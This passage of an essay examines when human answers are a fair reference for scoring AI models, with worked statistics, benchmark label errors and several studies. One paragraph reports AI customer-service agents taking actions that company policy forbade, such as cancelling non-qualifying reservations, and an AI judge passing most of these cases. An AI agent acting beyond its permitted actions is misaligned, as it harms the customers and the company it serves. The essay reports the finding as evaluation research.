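The first two terms on the right are mean squared errors against the true value. If the person's mistakes average zero and are unrelated to the AI's, the last term is zero. Every AI then scores worse than it should by the same amount, so the better AI still gets the better score.

But a person and an AI looking at the same misleading chart tend to err in the same direction. The table shows four AIs that see the same samples and have the same prior mean as the person. The prior and the noise both have a standard deviation of 0.2.

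| AI's weight on the sample | Real mean squared error | Measured against the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Bayesian) | 0.0200 | 0.0032 |
| 0.3 (same as the person) | 0.0232 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.0272 | 0.0008 |
| 0.1 | 0.0328 | 0.0032 |

All four AIs look much more accurate than they are. The evaluation also ranks the best AI behind two worse ones, and level with an AI that nearly ignores the data.

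The Bayesian AI's score drops most on surprising samples. For the sample of 0.60, its measured squared error is 0.0144, which equals the amount that under-reaction adds to the person's expected error. The evaluation therefore counts the person's extra error as the AI's.

Individual human answers also vary. In the chart study, their spread was about 0.28 on the slider. If this variation were unrelated to the AIs' mistakes, it would add about 0.08 to every measured error, which is many times larger than the differences between the AIs in the table.

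Weather forecasters have a similar problem, because their instruments make errors too. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) points out that the usual theory of scoring treats observations as perfect, and proposes scores that allow for errors in them. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) uses two records of past weather that disagree, and estimates the forecasts' scores twice, treating each record in turn as the truth.

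### Right-or-wrong grades

Human graders often just accept or reject an answer. Let θ be the model's true accuracy, s the rate at which graders accept right answers and a the rate at which they accept wrong ones. The measured accuracy, r, is the share of answers they accept:

r = sθ + a(1 − θ)

The first term counts right answers that graders accept, and the second counts wrong answers that they let through. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use this equation for AI judges, but it works equally well for people. With s = 0.9 and a = 0.2, it gives these scores:

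| True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 95% | 86.5% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 55% |

Taking human judgement as the truth lowers the scores of good models and raises those of poor ones. The gap between any two models is multiplied by s − a, which is 0.7 here, so a true difference of 5 points appears as 3.5. If each model answered its own random set of questions, an evaluator would need nearly four times as many questions as with correct answers to detect the difference between 95% and 90% with the same confidence.

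An evaluator who knows s and a can recover the true accuracy:

θ = (r − a) / (s − a)

Suppose graders accept a fraction s of correct answers and a fraction a of wrong ones. If s and a are unknown, the same score is consistent with many true accuracies. When the measured accuracy is 83%, the true accuracy is also 83% if the graders are perfect, but it is 90% if s = 0.9 and a = 0.2, and 97.5% if s = 0.85 and a = 0.05. To choose between these, the evaluator needs some answers whose correctness is known from another source.

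Knowing how often graders are right overall isn't enough. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly. A grader who accepts every answer will judge about 95% of them correctly, while the grader with s = 0.9 and a = 0.2 will judge only about 89.5% correctly. But the grader who accepts everything gives every model a score of 100%, so those scores can't be used to compare models.

Choi and colleagues found something similar among AI judges. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged those answers, it was right 84% of the time, only slightly better than accepting every answer. Correcting for its mistakes would take about four times as many human-checked answers as having people grade a random sample of GPT-5.5's work.

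If graders accept right answers at the same rate s for every model, and wrong answers at the same rate a, the ranking is still correct as long as s is larger than a. But graders may find one model's style harder to follow. Suppose they accept 80% of the right answers from a model with 95% accuracy, 90% of the right answers from a model with 90% accuracy, and 20% of the wrong answers from both. The better model then scores 77% and the worse one 83%.

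*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026), for example, studied a common automatic scoring rule that looks for a final answer in a fixed format and compares it with the reference. On multiple-choice questions, the rule underestimated the accuracy of Qwen-3 32B by 23.8 percentage points but was almost exactly right for Gemma-3 27B. As a result, Qwen-3 32B fell about 18 places among 36 models. To decide which answers were actually correct, the researchers used labels from another AI model, which matched those of human evaluators 97.5% of the time.

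### When the model makes the same mistakes as the labels

A ranking can also reverse because a model has learned the mistakes in the reference answers. For example, a test of 100 yes-or-no questions might have 10 wrong answers in its key. A model that answers 96 questions correctly, including those 10, loses 10 points and scores 86%. Another model that answers only 88 correctly but makes all 10 of the key's mistakes gets credit for them and scores 98%.

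For questions with two possible answers, the general formula is

score = θ − e + 2c

where e is the share of questions with a wrong label and c is the share on which the model and the label are both wrong. The score exceeds the true accuracy if the model repeats more than half of the label errors. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated to the label errors, they would score 86.8% and 80.4%, in the right order.

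Medical researchers have worried about this for decades, because they often have to evaluate a new diagnostic test by comparing it with an imperfect older one. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) explains that such a comparison gives only the new test's "apparent" accuracy. The paper quotes a 1988 warning by Boyko, Alderman and Baron against comparing two tests that are likely to make errors on the same patients, unless the researchers can work out the size of the resulting bias. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) derives formulas for the bias that an imperfect reference causes, including when the tests' errors are related.

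AI models can learn the errors in human labels, since people often produce a model's training and test labels in the same way. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example from tests in which a system turns a question into a database query. After the paper corrected the annotations, a system called CHESS gained credit for 26 answers and lost it for 4. On three questions, CHESS's result changed from wrong to right, while the result of another system, CodeS, changed from right to wrong because it had been getting credit for matching faulty references. The ranking of systems on the corrected questions was only weakly correlated with the original ranking.

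Label errors are especially common in tests built from questions that models appear to get wrong. Suppose 3% of the labels in a large collection are wrong, and a model gives the true answer to all of those questions and to 95% of the others. Among 1,000 questions, the model's answer would disagree with the label on 30 questions where the label is wrong and about 49 where it is correct. A "hard" test made from these questions would have the wrong label on 38% of them.

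*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports effects of this size in image recognition. On one hard benchmark, correcting the labels raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5% to 53.0%. For the five most accurate models, between 31% and 37% of apparent errors were on mislabeled images. The two judges that flagged these labels missed about a third of the wrong labels a human annotator found, so the real effect may be larger.

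### Does AI help people read X-rays?

The choice of reference can also change whether an AI tool appears useful. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Each student judged the images once alone and once with an AI classifier, at least 28 days apart, and about half used the AI first. In the AI session, students gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had chosen the images so that the AI agreed with the labels on only 70% of them, to see when students would trust it.

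Doctors grade osteoarthritis from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe). In the public repository that supplied the original labels, 25 of the 50 knees were labelled grade 0 and 25 were labelled grade 2 or above. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the images again without seeing those labels. They put 23 of the knees at grade 1, which is too uncertain to count as healthy or diseased.

The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the repository's labels. On the other 27 images, scored against the panel's grades, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Because these percentages come from different sets of images, they don't show what changing the labels did. The next table separates the effect of the labels from the effect of the images. An odds ratio above 1 means students did better with the AI,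 and the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect.

| Images | Reference | Odds ratio with AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Repository | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| 27 clear cases | Repository | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| 27 clear cases | Panel | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| 23 uncertain cases | Repository | 1.37 | below 0.001 |
| All 50 | Panel, uncertain cases count as healthy | 1.02 | 0.841 |
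| All 50 | Panel, uncertain cases count as diseased | 1.11 | 0.271 |

On the 27 clear cases, both references give nearly the same small benefit, so the benefit shrank mainly because the researchers left out the uncertain images. The last two rows test the labels themselves more fairly because they keep all 50 images. In both rows, the benefit is smaller and no longer distinguishable from chance.

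Much of the original improvement therefore came from images that the panel couldn't classify. On these, seeing the AI's answer led students to switch to the repository's label 116 times and away from it 26 times. The AI was trained on other images with labels from the same repository, so students may have learned from its answers how doubtful cases were usually labelled there. However, Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the AI especially favoured the repository's labels on disputed images. It agreed with them on 61% of the images where the panel had changed the grade enough to matter, and on 82% of the rest.

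The choice of reference also affected when students were judged to have trusted the AI too much. The panel found disease in five knees that were labelled healthy in the repository. The AI had also found disease in three of these, and students agreed with it 101 times on those three images. These agreements counted as over-reliance under the repository's labels but as justified trust under the panel's grades. The AI had classed the other two knees as healthy, and 51 agreements with it on those knees changed from justified trust to over-reliance when the panel's grades were used.

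The panel's grades aren't the true value either. Before discussing the images, its members agreed on healthy versus diseased with a kappa of only 0.38, and their grades tended to be higher than the repository's. The study used too few images to rule out a useful benefit from the AI. It does show that two references based on expert judgement can lead to different conclusions about the same decisions.

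### Labels that other people don't accept

Even when people write a benchmark's labels, other people may disagree with those labels. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 items from each of nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social reasoning. They recruited 117 people online, who rated each possible answer on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, people's answers matched the benchmark's label 69.7% of the time.

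| Benchmark | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 88% |
| Irony | 73% |
| Dark humour | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | 72% |
| Everyday social situations | 68% |
| Supportive or unsupportive language | 45% |

On the last benchmark, people agreed with the labels less than 50% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For example, the statement "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is labelled unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

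Disagreement among people and wrong labels can both lower the overall figure, so it doesn't mean that 30% of the labels are wrong. Agreement would be 70% if seven people out of ten chose the label on every item, and the majority would then accept every label. It would also be 70% if everyone agreed with one another but the label was wrong on 30% of items. The actual result seems to be a mixture of the two. People often gave middling ratings, sometimes with high confidence, and on some items they split into opposing groups.

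A model that answered exactly like a randomly chosen participant would score about 70% on these tests. A model that scored 95% would predict the labels better but be less like the people the tests are supposed to represent. This matters because Ying and colleagues are concerned with claims that AI thinks as people do. They accept that a test of theorem proving, for example, shouldn't reward human mistakes.

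### Developers' estimates of how much AI helps

People can also be wrong about an AI's effect on their own work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared software developers' impressions of AI tools with the time their tasks took. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task.

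| Source | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured time | 19% longer |

If a task took 100 minutes without AI, the developers' own estimate implies 80 minutes with AI, but the measured effect implies 119. An evaluation that used their estimate as its reference answer would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

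The developers also reported the measured times themselves. But reporting how long a task just took is easier than imagining how long it would have taken under other conditions, and the developers usually recorded their screens, which allowed some checking. Although they misjudged the tool's effect, they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it.

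The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to experts working on large projects they knew well, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first study and 4% less for new recruits, although both confidence intervals include zero. The real benefit was probably larger, because the experiment missed many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

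By then, people's estimates had grown too. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because people used AI for quick tasks that weren't very important. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 result. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

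In a more recent experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people are with AI than without it. But the result comes from the program's running time rather than anyone's impression.

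Errors in human data matter less when they affect every model equally. METR also estimates AI "time horizons", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, notes that the calculation treats the human times as exact. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. But multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change their growth rate, so the estimated doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The growth rate could be affected if, for example, the people who timed the harder tasks were also more skilled.

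### When human judgement is the thing being measured

There may be no true value behind human judgement when the question is whether people prefer one answer to another or find a joke offensive. If most people find the joke offensive, no measurement can show that they don't. Ying and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to score models on such questions against a single fixed label, and that models should instead match the range of answers people give.

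This objection is right about what such an evaluation should measure, but it doesn't make any particular rater's answer correct. The aim is usually to measure how a whole population would respond, such as the share of adults in a country who would find the joke offensive. That share has a true value, and a few raters are a small sample for estimating it.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A panel of three randomly chosen raters will favour B 35% of the time. If a test consisted of many such pairs, a model that always picked the answer most people prefer would score only 65% against the panels' majority votes, and 60% against single raters. Paying the raters to be more careful wouldn't help, because they have made no mistakes. Adding more raters would help, but only if they don't all come from one group, such as young people.

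In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers from AI models. The researchers dropped one person who agreed with the other five less than those five agreed with each other, then scored AI judges against all 600 remaining verdicts. The person they dropped might have been careless if the questions had factual answers, but if the questions were about taste, the researchers may have removed a real minority view. The remaining five still agreed only moderately, mostly because some saw a tie where others had a preference, so no AI judge could match every verdict.

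Many preference labels also depend on facts. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined benchmarks in which people had chosen the better of two answers to a question about an image. It found many mistakes in these choices and corrected them before testing any AI judges. A person may sincerely prefer a detailed answer, but it isn't the better answer if it describes something that isn't in the image.

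The developers judged both how working with AI felt and whether it saved time. Some said it took less effort, and one compared going back to the old way with walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers are the authority on how the work feels, so evaluators who want to know whether they like a tool should ask them. But the 2025 trial shows that they can be wrong about whether it saves time.

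## When is human judgement a fair reference for an AI's estimates?

Whether human judgement is a fair reference depends on how the evaluator uses it. If it serves as the correct answer, it has to be accurate, because the AI loses marks for differing from it. It can be wrong if it is only a baseline for how well people do, but those people must have faced the same task as the AI.

### Checking reference answers

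Before using human answers as references, an evaluator needs to know how accurate people are on similar items whose true values come from another source. The image collection CIFAR-10H allows this check because it contains both ordinary people's labels and the images' original labels. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found in *AltRA-Test* that the average person matched the original label on 94% of the images they used. Labels from one such person could separate a good model from a poor one, but would be less reliable for separating two good ones. If a model were right on 97% of the images, and its mistakes were unrelated to the person's, the person would be wrong in about two-thirds of their disagreements.

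Evaluators often report how consistent their raters are instead, because this doesn't require true values, but a rater can be consistently wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, an AI judge read 2,160 conversations between AI agents and simulated customers. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's check of the final database only 56.2% of the time. In 11 conversations, human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a change the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that didn't qualify. The judge passed at least 10 of them. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had happened, but it used part of the answer key, which a company serving real customers wouldn't have.

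### What the usual remedies fix

Averaging several people's answers does not remove the errors they share. Based on the chart study's figures for samples whose correlation was 0.4 too high, the typical error would be about 5.2 points of divergence for the average of 25 people and 4.6 for the average of 100. Even a much larger crowd of this kind would not get below the shared error of 4.4.

Expert adjudication has a similar gap, because the expert usually sees only the items on which the first two raters disagree. Suppose each rater is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and the expert is always right. If the raters' mistakes are independent, they are both wrong on 1% of questions, so 1% of the final answers are wrong. If half of each rater's mistakes are on questions they both get wrong, that rises to 5%. Having the expert also check a random sample of the agreed answers would reveal the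 problem.

An evaluator can avoid relying on human judgement by waiting for the outcome, as Douven did with prediction-market questions. This takes time, and it takes many questions because an event with a 70% probability still fails to happen 30% of the time. Evaluators also never see some outcomes. If a doctor treats a patient because an AI predicted the patient would get worse, nobody learns what would have happened without the treatment.

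Simulated data provide exact true values immediately, but the researcher has to choose the noise. A simulation with only bell-curve noise can't show whether people are good at spotting faulty instruments.

When human answers are cheap and true values are expensive, a small audit can correct the score. The evaluator scores the AI against human answers on every item, then finds the true values for a random few. For squared error, the correction is

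corrected error = error against people on all items + average of (real error − error against people) on the audited items

In the earlier example of four AIs scored against an under-reacting person, the Bayesian AI's measured error was too low by 0.0168, which an evaluator could estimate from a large enough audit and add back. But the measured error of the AI that reacted exactly as the person did was too low by 0.0232. If the evaluator added 0.0168 to both errors, the worse AI would still rank first, so each AI needs its own audit.

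The choice of items to audit affects how precise the correction is. Choi and colleagues group an AI's answers by its stated confidence, check a random sample from each group, and weight each group's accuracy by its size. The result is valid even if the stated confidence is unreliable. In simulated audits of 200 answers from GPT-5.5, the estimate's typical error was 4.56 percentage points when they checked equal numbers from every group and 2.46 points when the numbers were proportional to group size. A plain random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points, so a poor choice of groups and sample sizes can make the estimate less precise than not grouping at all.

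Choi and colleagues also asked whether an AI judge could reduce the number of human checks. Even under ideal assumptions, it did so for only 6 of 56 combinations of model and judge on text questions, and for none on questions with images.

Reporting the full range of human answers shows whether people broadly agree or whether the average hides two opposing groups, but not whether any of them are right. If everyone sees the same misleading chart, their answers may run from 0.1 to 0.5 when the true value is 0.03.

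### Giving people and AI the same task

Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline set criteria for calling a human decision flawed, which are also a good test of a human baseline. The researcher must give participants the information a rational agent would need, and must define the decision problem completely by specifying the unknown quantity, the process that produces the evidence, the possible responses and the scoring rule. In the chart study, these were the true μ, the model that generated the dots, the slider positions and the divergence score.

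Studies can score people unfairly even when the task looks clear. Hullman writes that researchers often scored answers by a different rule from the one they had given participants. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that two quantities are unrelated and a 40% chance that their correlation is 0.5. The chart study's first slider asked for the most likely relationship, so this person should answer 0. But that answer has an expected squared error of 0.10, while the best answer by that measure, 0.2, has 0.06. A researcher who scores by squared error would therefore penalize this person for following the instructions.

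Some researchers leave out information to make an experiment more like real life, where people have to rely on their own experience. Hullman argues that this is a mistake, because each participant fills in the gaps differently and nobody knows whether the resulting mix of assumptions resembles real decisions. Differences in how people understood the task may therefore explain some of the wide spread of answers in the chart study.

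In a fair comparison, people and the AI should get the same information. If the AI's prompt describes the noise and includes worked examples, people should get the same description and examples. People should also have a reason to try, such as a bonus calculated with the same scoring rule used for the AI.

How people see the material matters as much as what they know. In the image experiments by Kang and colleagues, people who read the question first and then looked at the image for as long as they liked were 14 percentage points more accurate than people who only glimpsed the image before the question. On one benchmark, accuracy varied by 24 points between viewing conditions. Some benchmarks originally had more than two possible answers, and restoring those answers lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points.

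The largest discrepancy was on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images. Its published human accuracy is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants reached only 60.6% in the best condition, with two answers to choose from. They saw images at most 6.7 inches wide and couldn't zoom, so some details may have been invisible. Kang and colleagues recommend showing the question first, setting no time limit, and either letting people zoom or stating that the display limited their score. Of the 101 benchmark reports they audited, only one gave a time limit for its human participants and only one gave the screen resolution.

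*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks AI developers to describe the participants in a human baseline, how they were recruited and what was done to get them to perform well. Developers without a baseline should explain why one wouldn't be appropriate or feasible and offer another comparison. If people graded the answers, developers should report how much the graders agreed. The standard cites Wei and colleagues (2025), who also wrote a checklist for human baselines, on the common practice of reporting that a model scored "above human average" without defining which humans. These rules cover only disclosure, so a developer could satisfy them with a poor baseline by describing it fully.

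*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three leading models from spring 2025 with the standard. Developers included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a way to measure general intelligence against human abilities. People and AI systems should get the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. The people should be a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. The AI's result should be the percentage of these people it outperforms.

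A sample of the general adult population suits questions about general ability, but not specialist work. An AI that reads X-rays better than 90% of adults may still be worse than every radiologist. A percentile also doesn't measure distance from the truth, so an AI could outperform 99% of people on a misleading chart and still be badly wrong.

### Can a model take a human rater's place?

Researchers who want to save money may ask whether an AI can replace one of their raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

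1. The people and the AI rate the same items.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and measures how closely that person's answer to each item matches the other people's answers. The researcher then does the same for the AI's answer.
3. The researcher counts the share of items on which the AI matched the others at least as well as the left-out person did, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the AI. Ties count for both.
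4. The AI beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the AI's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of them.

The next table applies the second step to one chart about name lengths. Three people answer 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. One AI answers 0.20, and another gives the true value of 0.03. The measure for numerical answers is the root mean squared distance from the two remaining people's answers, so lower is better.

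| Person left out | That person's distance | Distance of the AI that says 0.20 | Distance of the AI that says 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one who said 0.10 | 0.158 | 0.071 | 0.226 |
| The one who said 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.197 |
| The one who said 0.30 | 0.158 | 0.071 | 0.130 |

The AI that repeats the people's average wins twice and ties once. The AI that is exactly right beats only the person who was furthest from the truth. If this pattern held on every chart, the first AI would pass and the second would fail.

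The test doesn't use the true value. Calderon and colleagues prove that an AI gets the highest possible score by giving the raters' average for numerical answers, or their majority vote for labels. Passing therefore shows that the AI is interchangeable with a typical rater. Concluding that the AI is accurate requires separate evidence that the raters are accurate.

In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, people rating summaries for consistency gave the top mark 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small model, also tended to give the top mark and scored 0.87 on this aspect, compared with about 0.45 for other models. Yet across all four aspects of the summaries, the correlation between its ratings and people's was only 0.12. The researchers suggest an adjustment for datasets in which one answer dominates.

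The original test requires the same people to rate every item, but the version by Omar and colleagues does not. This version replaces one of three human ratings on each item with the AI's rating and measures how much the raters' agreement changes. To pass, the AI must not increase disagreement by more than 10%, after allowing for chance. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 95 of 201 model-dataset combinations when each used its best prompt.

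Omar and colleagues also checked the test against known answers. In simulations with 200 items, it accepted 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. On CIFAR-10H, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test can therefore track accuracy well when people are usually right and mostly make independent mistakes. Omar and colleagues say it can't detect errors that the AI shares with people.

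The test also becomes unreliable when people hardly agree. A simulated model that answered at random started to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. A model can also pass overall but not match a smaller group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models could replace a typical rater, but three of them failed when the researchers tested them against Latinx raters separately.

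Agreement can also be misleading when the purpose is to compare two systems. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) used an AI judge to rate how well generated images showed the intended subject, on a scale from 0 to 2. Four people rated 168 of the images. The judge agreed with their majority verdict with a kappa of 0.729, which was higher than the agreement between any two of the people. This is partly because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's. Against individual people, the judge's kappa was between 0.532 and 0.581, close to the average of 0.531 between pairs of people.

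Xu and colleagues then tested the image generator on 40 new prompts, giving it either a short, correct description of the subject or its own longer plan. The judge rated images from the short descriptions 0.38 higher, but two human raters rated them only 0.03 higher, with a standard error of 0.11 on each difference. An earlier check had found no bias, but it couldn't have detected one smaller than about 0.45. The two estimates differ by 2.2 standard errors, though the new evidence comes from only 40 prompts and two people. Xu and colleagues still dropped their claim that the short descriptions were better and concluded only that they were as good.

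### A protocol for an estimation task

Suppose researchers want to know whether people's estimates of a slope are a fair reference for an AI's. They could test this as follows:

1. Draw true slopes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Label the quantities "x" and "y", and tell both the people and the AI how the slopes were chosen.
2. Generate one set of charts with a sampling noise of 0.2. In a second set, make 10% of the samples junk, with a noise of 0.8. State which set each chart comes from and how noisy that set is.
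3. Choose charts by the slope they show, never by their distance from the true slope. Only about one chart in 200 in the clean set will show a slope of at least 0.8 in either direction, so generate thousands and keep enough surprising ones. Weight the results by how common each kind of chart originally was.
4. Give people and the AI the same charts and instructions, and score both by squared error. If answers vary as much as in the chart study, 50 people per chart will give an average with a standard error of about 0.04. Ask the AI about each chart 30 times in separate conversations.
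5. Report the typical error of a single answer and the error of the average answer. Include the correct Bayesian calculation and a rule that always answers 0 for comparison.
6. Group the results by surprise (the slope shown) and separately by extremeness (its distance from the true slope).

The table gives the expected squared errors for two fixed habits, before adding any random variation in people's answers.

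| Type of noise | Slope shown | Always a weight of 0.5 | Always a weight of 0.3 | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.046 | 0.020 |
| 10% junk | 0.2 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| 10% junk | 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.061 |

A person who always discounts the sample does nearly as well as possible on the surprising junk-set charts but has more than twice the minimum possible error on the clean ones. A person who can judge reliability would weight a slope of 0.8 at about 0.5 in the clean set and 0.25 in the junk set. Grouping charts by extremeness alone would hide the difference between these two people, because the one who always discounts beats the Bayesian calculation on extreme samples even when the data are clean.

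A second round with named topics and measured correlations would separate the value of people's knowledge from the value of their caution.

The researchers can then score several AIs twice, once against the true slopes and once against people's average answers. If the AIs rank in the same order both times for every type of noise, people's average is a reasonable reference for ranking AIs on similar data. If the order changes, the human answers are still a fair baseline, but the answer key should come from true values or an audited correction.
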